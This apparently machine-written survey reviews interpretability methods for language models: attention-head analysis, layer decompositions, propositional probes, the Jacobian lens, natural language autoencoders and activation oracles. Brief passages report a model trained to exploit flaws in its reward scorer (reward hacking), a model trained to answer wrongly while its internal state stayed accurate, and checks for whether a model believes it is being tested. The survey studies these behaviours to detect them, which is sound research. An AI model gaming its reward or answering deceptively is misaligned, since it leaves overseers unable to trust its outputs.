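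A language model then wrote a short description of each signal, and a judge model tried to use the description to distinguish texts with a strong signal from random ones. According to a statistical test, the description helped for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. This test is fairly easy to pass, since even a vague description can beat chance. The judge's median accuracy was between 60% and 70%, compared with 76% for sparse autoencoder features in earlier work.

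Some of the descriptions are still informative. When a prompt named Jack and then Kelly, and Jack gave away a basketball, four heads in GPT-2 Small marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head wrote the same feature at the end of the prompt, and a later head matched the two and copied "Kelly". This resembles the order marks from the binding experiments. When the right answer was the first of the two names, the later head received different signals, and their descriptions were much vaguer. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the order of the names. A list of the heads would not show these differences.

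The method did less well at explaining how the model recalls a fact. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-2-2B answers "Austin". In the trace, an MLP in layer 17 adds a feature at the last token, which leads a head in layer 18 to attend to "Dallas" and copy "Austin". But the method doesn't trace what causes an MLP to write a signal, so it doesn't explain why the layer 17 MLP added that feature. Several other signals have the description "predictable continuations", which could apply to almost any sentence.

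To trace connections, Chen and colleagues instead start with the score of the predicted token and divide credit for it among the components that contributed, treating queries, keys and values separately. On the Mary and John task, their method recovered connections that earlier patching experiments had found. For example, the heads that suppress the repeated name always appeared among the inputs to the queries of the heads that copy the answer, and usually ranked first.

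However, a component can contribute to an answer without causing it. Components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. When Chen and colleagues removed the repeated name, the share of traces that included the components known to matter in layers 2 to 6 fell by 30 to 70 percentage points, while the share for those in the first layer barely changed. Without such a comparison, researchers cannot use a trace of a single prompt to distinguish the task's circuit from components that are always active.

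*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the same heads' weights into smaller parts and gives another reason for caution. In one example, the most important part of a name-copying head suppressed a feature for predicting a male name and promoted one for predicting a female name. This helps the model choose Mary over John, but it wouldn't help with a choice between Mary and Susan.

### Comparisons that several heads share

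All these methods examine one head at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split the weights of a whole attention layer into simple parts that can extend across heads. Each part is a matrix $UV^\top$ that reads one direction and writes one direction. They trained the parts to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each token. The parts also had to preserve the model's output when an adversarial search chose which unneeded ones to remove. An attention score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query part and a key part.

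Their model was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. In its second attention layer, 15 query parts and 48 key parts were active. One query-key pair produced attention to recent tokens, including the previous one, in several heads at once. Removing that pair's query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. The heads appeared to copy mostly different information from those tokens, though the evidence for this is weak.

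Another pair connects the word "it" with verbs such as "is" and "seems". The pair often attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so it responds to words that tend to go together and only roughly to the grammatical relation between a verb and its subject.

Bushnaq and colleagues also show how a circuit can look simpler than it is. The model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "The princess lost". When they used an adversarial search, they needed 150 parts to explain this prediction, and the worst choice of removals still lowered the probability to 44%. Without the search, they found much smaller circuits that were easier to read. But those circuits often did better than the model, reaching almost 100% on the task, so they can't accurately describe how the model makes the prediction. The same problem probably affects other methods that keep a few components and remove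 the rest.

### What heads do on ordinary text

Most of these experiments start with a task and look for the heads that perform it. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead chose several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and studied what they do. Their interactive tool, *HeadVis*, shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and lists the features that contribute to any chosen attention score.

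In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". A query feature for the vowel sound matched a key feature for a line break after a similar sound, and the head then copied the line break. The pattern is the same as with Aunt Sally, except that the head matches sounds instead of words.

Earlier work had found a head that helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attended between the two pieces of a year, since the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed three separate clusters, one for each behaviour, and these three accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw. This is about as clear a case as they have found, but the description was still incomplete. When they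 tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not learned from the examples or the feature pairs.

Luger and colleagues also returned to a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It also worked on dialogue and on labelling the sentiment of a text. In each case, it seemed to match something the model had marked as relevant with a sign that the model was about to repeat it. The "relevant" features for different tasks were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. They think this is probably one general function, but they aren't sure, and they have no description precise enough to test on new examples.

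The most instructive case is a head that often attends between places. The test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one wasn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. If the head had no preference, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The vectors offer an explanation. Luger and colleagues took the head's query for each country and its key for each city, subtracted the averages, and compared them:

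| Comparison | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country's query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and keys of foreign cities | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream, before the head's weights | +0.17 |

The vectors for a country and its cities start out slightly similar, and the head's weights reverse this, so a city gets a low score when it belongs to the country. The rule is short, it predicts the head's scores on new sentences, and its cause is visible in the model.

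It describes ordinary text much less well. Some of the texts on which the head was most active weren't about places at all. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. In one text, its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in a phrase about having a laugh looks like nonsense.

Luger and colleagues found that this happened because an earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity in the text, which was about a trip to Zambia. The match was therefore between the Ivory Coast and Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. So the rule applies here in a looser form, but nobody could have seen this from the words alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only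 part of what the head does with places.

The same risk applies to any rule drawn from a narrow set of prompts, including those about the concordance heads and the directions for order and category. The rule may be true for those prompts but describe only a small part of what the head does.

### Four obstacles

Researchers can train a dictionary of simple features that reproduces much of an MLP layer's computation. Luger and colleagues name four obstacles to doing the same for attention.

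The most basic problem is that nobody knows what the right units of attention usually look like. Researchers have studied few heads closely, and particularly few of those that attend over long distances. They have also mostly studied one pair of tokens at a time, which would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". A head can carry out this rule by giving A a higher score than B.

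Many heads also have several functions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have multiple unrelated functions. A head can have several functions without superposition because it can write the output of each one in a different direction. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart.

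Conversely, several heads can share one function, though researchers disagree about how common this is. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report significant evidence for it in an 18-layer model (*Progress on Attention*), and He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that about 25% of the units they extracted were spread over several heads (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*). But Luger and colleagues, who are looking for a function that can be understood only by viewing several heads together, know of no confirmed example in a large language model. The attention to recent tokens that Bushnaq and colleagues found doesn't meet this standard, because it is visible in the individual heads.

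The last obstacle is the number of dimensions, which would remain a problem even if researchers found the right units. A head compares two vectors along as many as 64 or 128 dimensions, depending on the model, and a single function may need many of them. People have interpreted features with about two to six dimensions. The number of order directions that Lee and colleagues found is within this range, but the number of word-identity directions is above it. The answer-selection head may need even more dimensions.

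### Three ways to decompose an attention layer

Three methods try to replace the heads in a layer with a larger number of simpler units, each of which writes in a single direction. In principle, this deals with heads that have several functions and with functions that span several heads, because each function can have its own output direction. The methods differ in how they treat the attention pattern.

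An attention-output autoencoder is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the output of an attention layer. Kissane and colleagues trained such autoencoders on models with up to two billion parameters and found features for copying and for short-range and long-range context. The autoencoder's only input is the result of attention, so it can't explain why the heads attended where they did.

Jermyn and colleagues' multi-token transcoder predicts an attention layer's output from its input. Each feature activates at one token and moves to others along a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. One such feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.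 This is their main evidence that functions span several heads. Features also seemed to span layers, since an autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. They present all these results as preliminary. The method shows where information moves from and to, but it doesn't explain the attention patterns, which it takes from the original model.

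Low-rank sparse attention, developed by He and colleagues, is the only one of the three methods that learns its own comparisons. It replaces the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active at each token. In one example, the model adds 36 and 62, and three units carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that activates all three. In tests on the smaller Pythia-160M, a judge model rated the units about as easy to understand as autoencoder features.

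However, the comparisons themselves are not simpler. Accuracy fell when He and colleagues gave the units fewer query and key dimensions, so they kept the original number and made groups of units share a comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group of 128 units shares one 128-dimensional comparison. Most of the units never became active, and early attempts to find units that feed into each other's queries or keys failed.

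Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reproduce attention patterns from many one-dimensional comparisons, but couldn't match the patterns closely with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand features for copying earlier text accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding more features didn't improve it. They suspect that one-dimensional comparisons are too simple and have turned to comparisons with more dimensions. So far, the available methods are much better at separating what attention copies than at simplifying how it selects where to copy from.

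Each feature in these methods writes in a single direction, but a head that copies any word needs many output directions. The methods therefore split it into many features, such as one for copying "you" and another for copying surnames. A person might understand such a head more easily as one function. Luger and colleagues suggest trying the three methods on a few early heads that people already understand. For the head that handles years, long words and line breaks, a good decomposition should produce one unit for each behaviour, and the three units together should reproduce what the head writes.

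## Tools that describe relations in words

Decomposing an attention head produces directions and feature pairs that researchers still have to name. Several other tools describe token vectors in words, using short statements of fact, ranked lists of words, or whole paragraphs. These tools make a token vector much easier to read, but they don't all describe relations. "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." mentions the same people and jobs as "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse.", so a tool that only lists the concepts present gives the same output for both.

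A tool can also miss a relation if it reads only one vector at a time. Suppose a model links Greg to nursing by giving both words matching marks. The vector at "nurse" may then contain the job and a mark for "first" but not the name, so a tool that reads only this vector could at best report "the first job". To recover the link, the tool would have to compare this vector with those at the two names, or read a later vector where the model has already combined the name and the job.

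### Statements built from probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, compare vectors in this way. Their method reads the vectors of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and writes statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). It has three steps:

1. Four linear probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, scan the vector at every token. Each probe has one direction per value, such as Italy, and reports the value with the largest dot product. If every product is below a threshold, it reports nothing.
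2. For each country, occupation or food that the probes find, the method calculates how well its vector matches the vector at each name within the binding subspace.
3. It attaches the item to the name with the best match.

The match between the vectors $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ is

$$d(Z_s,Z_t)=Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t,$$

where $U$ contains 50 directions out of 5,120 and $S$ contains their strengths. To find these directions, Feng and colleagues took a text with two linked pairs and moved the marks of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess between the two answers. They then calculated which small changes, $x$ to the names' vectors and $y$ to the countries' vectors, would together restore the right answer. If $F$ is the average probability of the right answer, the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla_x\nabla_y F$ measures how strongly each pair of directions works together,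 and its singular value decomposition gives $U$ and $S$.

Each test text gave a country, an occupation and a food for two people, six facts in all. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on template sentences only. They then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the templates as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. For comparison, they asked the probed model about each fact directly and restricted its answers to the same lists of values.

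| Text | Probes: all six facts right | Probes: overlap | Asking the model: all six right | Asking the model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Stories after "Always answer the opposite." | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish, with a model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

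The overlap is the number of facts that appear in both the true list and the method's list, divided by the number that appear in either. It fell to 0.33 on the template sentences when a random subspace replaced the binding subspace. A method that found every item but linked only half of them to the right person would get this score, because it would have three correct facts, three wrong ones and three missing. The links therefore come from the binding subspace.

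Many of the errors on the stories come from the concept probes, which found the correct set of names in 99% of stories, countries in 92%, occupations in 88% and foods in 85%. If the probes' errors are independent, all the items would be right in about 68% of stories. The complete list of facts was right in 55%, so roughly a fifth of the stories with the right items would still have contained a wrong link.

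The last two rows of the table show why such a tool might be useful. Telling the model to answer the opposite ruined its answers but did not change the probes' accuracy, so the vectors still recorded the stated facts. The result for the model trained to answer wrongly is weaker. The probes still got nearly five of the six facts right on average, but the share of complete lists fell from 26% to 9%. In a test with gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, which suggests that stereotypes affect both how the model links people to attributes and how it answers.

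These statements record which person goes with which attribute, but the method doesn't detect the relation between them. Each kind of attribute has only one predicate, so once the method has linked Carol to Italy, it writes LivesIn(Carol, Italy) because Italy is a country. It would presumably write the same if the text said that Carol had left Italy. The match is also symmetric, so the method can't distinguish "Greg trusts Laura" from "Laura trusts Greg".

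Each probe is also limited to a fixed list of 14 to 60 values, so an occupation missing from the list can't appear in any statement. When the text mentioned three people, the match didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, even though exchanging components within the same 50 directions did swap their links. Feng and colleagues concluded that the method may be too noisy for more than two people.

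### Labels for the relation between two words

Researchers can also train a probe to name the relation. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) took pairs of words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and put them into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". They trained a linear probe to classify each pair as synonyms, antonyms, a general term followed by a more specific one, a specific term followed by a more general one, or unrelated. The probe's input was the average of all the token vectors in the sentence.

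Guessing among five labels would be right about 20% of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy at the best layer was 98% for antonyms, 74% for synonyms, 75% for hypernymy and 84% for hyponymy. The last two relations differ only in which word is more general. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs, so the probe couldn't rely on memorized words.

Diera and Scherp tested whether the vectors represent a relation's direction by reversing the words in each pair and swapping the two labels. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy and from 89% to 65% for hyponymy. They interpret this as a failure to represent direction in a balanced way, but the scores still mean that the vectors contain a good deal of information about which word came first. A probe that ignored word order would give a pair the same label both ways round, so it would get the reversed pair wrong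 whenever it got the original right.

Researchers also looked for the relations in the features of sparse autoencoders. For each relation, they chose the 256 features out of 32,768 with the most weight in a probe for that relation. Adding these features to sentences about unrelated words raised the share of sentences that the probe labelled with the target relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from sentences that contained the relation made the probe's label wrong in 24% to 62% of cases. Random sets of 256 features had less than a tenth of the effect.

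This is weak evidence about the language model, because Diera and Scherp selected the features by their weight in the probe and then measured the effect on the probe. They say they make no claim about the model's own predictions. Nobody can read the 256 features as a description of "opposite of", so the only readable part is the label, which the researchers supplied.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens can output any single token in the model's vocabulary, so it doesn't need a list of concepts. Rohweder and colleagues adapted it to predict which relations a linear map would fit.

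For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change to the vector at position $t$ would change the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. They average the results over positions and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t .$$

To read a vector $h$ from that layer, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own output step:

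$$\text{lens}(h)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

The result is a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Each word has one lens vector, the direction in the layer that raises that word's score.

The calculation resembles the one Hernandez and colleagues used to find a linear map for a relation such as "plays the instrument". They averaged over a few examples of one relation, which kept what was specific to it. Gurnee and colleagues average over many kinds of text to separate the model's general tendency to mention a concept from how it uses the concept in one context. That use includes the concept's role in a sentence, so the averaging removes much of the information needed to describe a relation.

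The lens is good at finding concepts that the model uses without mentioning them. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model relies on it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". They placed the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, calculated the vector's coordinates $c$ along them, and swapped the coordinates:

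$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the swap. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such two-step prompts, the exchange produced the answer for the substituted concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens vector for "spider" might have worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8". But exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, so the model seems to use the spider before it has computed the number.

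Gurnee and colleagues also tested the same exchange on several relations. They replaced "France" with "China" in the model's state on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the corresponding fact about China. Across 16 relations involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that had been only weakly present in the lens. The successes suggest that the model keeps the relation separate from the subject, in a part of the state that the edit doesn't change, because the same edit to the subject works with different relations.

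The lens can read only a small part of a vector, but that part affects the model's answers more than the rest does. Gurnee and colleagues used another method to estimate the vectors for unspoken concepts, then split each one into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the readable part.

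Some processing bypasses this part. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" after a Spanish passage, the model answered that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The lens can also miss grammar. In one text, the next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one whether or not it was asked for the part of speech, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when it was asked. If subject and object roles behave the same way, a model could use them without their appearing in the list.

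Gurnee and colleagues call the lens's output a bag of concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are connected, and they think the model may well impose further structure that the lens can't show. A larger vocabulary wouldn't solve this, because the lens has one vector for "duck", which could respond equally to a duck on top and a duck underneath. The two scenes might still produce different lists if these included words such as "above", but a reader would have to infer what was above what.

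### Descriptions that another model can turn back into a vector

A sentence can state a relation that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a vector in ordinary prose and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The first is called the verbalizer and the second the reconstructor. If $z$ is the description of a vector $h$, training reduces

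$$\mathbb E\,\|h-\text{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer initially produced nonsense because it had never received a vector from a middle layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is zero for a reconstructor that always returns the average vector and one for perfect reconstruction. The fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after this initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

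Researchers can edit the descriptions to change what the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone who saw a carrot, the description of its vector at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, converted both versions of the description into vectors, and added a multiple of the difference between them to the model's own vector. In about half of the samples, the second line then ended with a rhyme that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house".

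Another edit comes closer to changing a relation. The model was given a rule that rewarded even numbers, and it almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions at the end of the rule so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Adding the resulting difference vector made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. However, the edit replaced one word with another. A stricter test would keep all the words and exchange their roles, turning "even numbers are rewarded and odd numbers are penalised" into "odd numbers are rewarded and even numbers are penalised". None of the tests of descriptions discussed here does this.

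A high reconstruction score can't replace such a test, because a description that leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained could omit everything that links Greg to nursing. The 50 binding directions in Tulu-2-13b make up only about 1% of the dimensions. The Jacobian lens experiments also show that a small share of a vector's variance can have most of the effect on an answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing a description, translating it into French or shuffling its bullet points lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the usable information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

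In a practical test, an automated investigator had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The model had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. With natural language autoencoders, the investigator could identify this cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoders' descriptions mainly helped the investigator connect a habit it had already noticed to exploiting the scoring system, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits it found.

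### How much of a description is invented

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that many specific statements in the descriptions are false. The verbalizer sometimes quotes sentences that the text doesn't contain, or names a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports their finding that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. "Ann loves pie" would probably count as a claim about an entity or a detail, so a single description would be poor evidence for it.

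Claims in the descriptions are more likely to be true if they recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to identify individual errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check anything important by other means.

Researchers used descriptions in words to study why Opus 4.6 reported the correct result of a sum, 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used it instead of the calculator's result, which gave the researchers a connection between tokens to look for. They tested this explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. The graph provided evidence for the connection by showing that the final answer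 drew on both numbers, but more strongly on 491.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a more serious problem. It repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, but in one version Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions for the initial stage. In that version, 99.3% of the autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the ordinary version's 70%. Even in the ordinary version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

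The last paragraph of a description may explain why false descriptions can work so well. It usually contains the latest token and possible continuations, and Claude mostly quoted this token correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on such last paragraphs explained 67% of the variance. If most of the score comes from identifying the latest token, training does little to make the verbalizer record which of several people earlier in the text did what. The false claims may also contain useful information, since they often resemble the real topic.

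Qwen2.5-7B is small, and the experiment used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version of the same training. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder made plausible claims far more often while explaining only 61% of the variance. So the 7.6% rate may not apply to larger models, but the comparison confirms that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more accurate descriptions.

### Questions about a vector

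A description of a vector may leave out the relation a researcher wants to know about, such as who loves pie. With a tool that answers questions, the researcher can ask about that relation directly. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use the name "activation oracles" for language models trained to answer questions about another model's vectors. They found that an oracle does better if it is first trained on a general task, such as reproducing the text that led to a vector.

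Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles in several ways. Starting from a verbalizer worked better than starting from an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6. Training on the preceding 1 to 50 tokens often worked about as well and took less compute. However, some oracles trained heavily on this task later produced attempts to reproduce the text instead of answers to the question.

Rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by about 10%. The oracles also produced confident but made-up answers. In one test, the model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks, and an oracle attributed the answer to how memorable a brand name was, which was irrelevant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a single, narrow set of training questions, which probably made both problems worse.

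Questions about relations carry an extra risk because they can state the link being tested. An oracle asked "Does Ann love pie?" can say yes without finding that link in the vector. A fairer test would ask the oracle the same question about vectors from two texts that use the same words but pair the people with different foods. Even a perfect oracle could fail if it received only the vector at "pie" and that vector identified the person by a mark instead of a name. Giving it the vectors at the names as well would remove this difficulty.

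### Features, neurons and relations

Most of these tools treat a concept as a direction, but that direction may depend on the concept's role. Wattenberg and Viégas predicted in 2024 that sparse autoencoders would find echo features, copies of the same concept for different roles. Diera and Scherp selected features by relation, so their experiment can't show whether "dog" has one feature as the first word of a pair and another as the second. Zhang and McCoy obtained separate features for "carpenter" as subject and as object, but they had built their dictionary from those roles.

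Work by Bogdan and Lindsey, which Gurnee and colleagues summarise, comes closer to an independent test. They found that models represent the same name or trait in one format for the entity under discussion and in another for an entity mentioned earlier. The models could use only the first format to answer explicit questions. The 2024 argument predicts this sort of duplication, so a tool may recognise a name in one role and miss it in the other. But the roles here are "current" and "previous", which don't record how the two entities are related. Stronger evidence for the predicted code would be a single linear map that turned many features of one format into their counterparts in the other.

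Individual neurons may offer a simpler set of units. Cammarata reported in October 2026 that neurons were more readable than earlier work had suggested, and researchers at Anthropic reported the same in November. One objection is that larger models need far more neurons per token. If processing a token takes hundreds of thousands of neurons, the description will be long even if every neuron has a clear label.

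Readable neurons could help most with facts stored in the weights. Each neuron works like a small rule that adds one thing to the token vector if the vector contains another. If a neuron responded to Miles Davis and added "trumpet", labels for its input and output would describe an association that an experimenter could test by switching the neuron off. The labels wouldn't specify the relation, such as whether Davis played trumpets or sold them. And if Ravfogel and colleagues are right that the subject's vector can already contain the answers, some neurons may only select an answer and store no fact about Davis.

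Settling the dispute would tell us much less about links stated in the text. An MLP neuron can respond to Ann and pie together only after attention has brought information about both to the same token position. The comparison that finds the right person happens in the query-key circuits, which contain no MLP neurons, so knowing the function of every neuron would not be enough to show how the model matched Ann with the pie.

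### Checks by human readers

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether a description is understandable, as they did for neurons and for the signals between attention heads. In the work on natural language autoencoders, two researchers checked an automatic grader by grading 186 descriptions by hand for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They agreed with the grader 97% of the time. Two researchers also graded 22 of the investigator's reports to calibrate another grader.

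Both checks concern whether a theme or a conclusion is present, so they don't require a reader to work out how the people in the text relate to one another. For example, a person could recognise "this looks like a safety test" in a description even if it reversed everyone's role in the text. To test whether people can read relations, one could give them descriptions from two texts that differ only in who did what, and ask them to match each description to its text.
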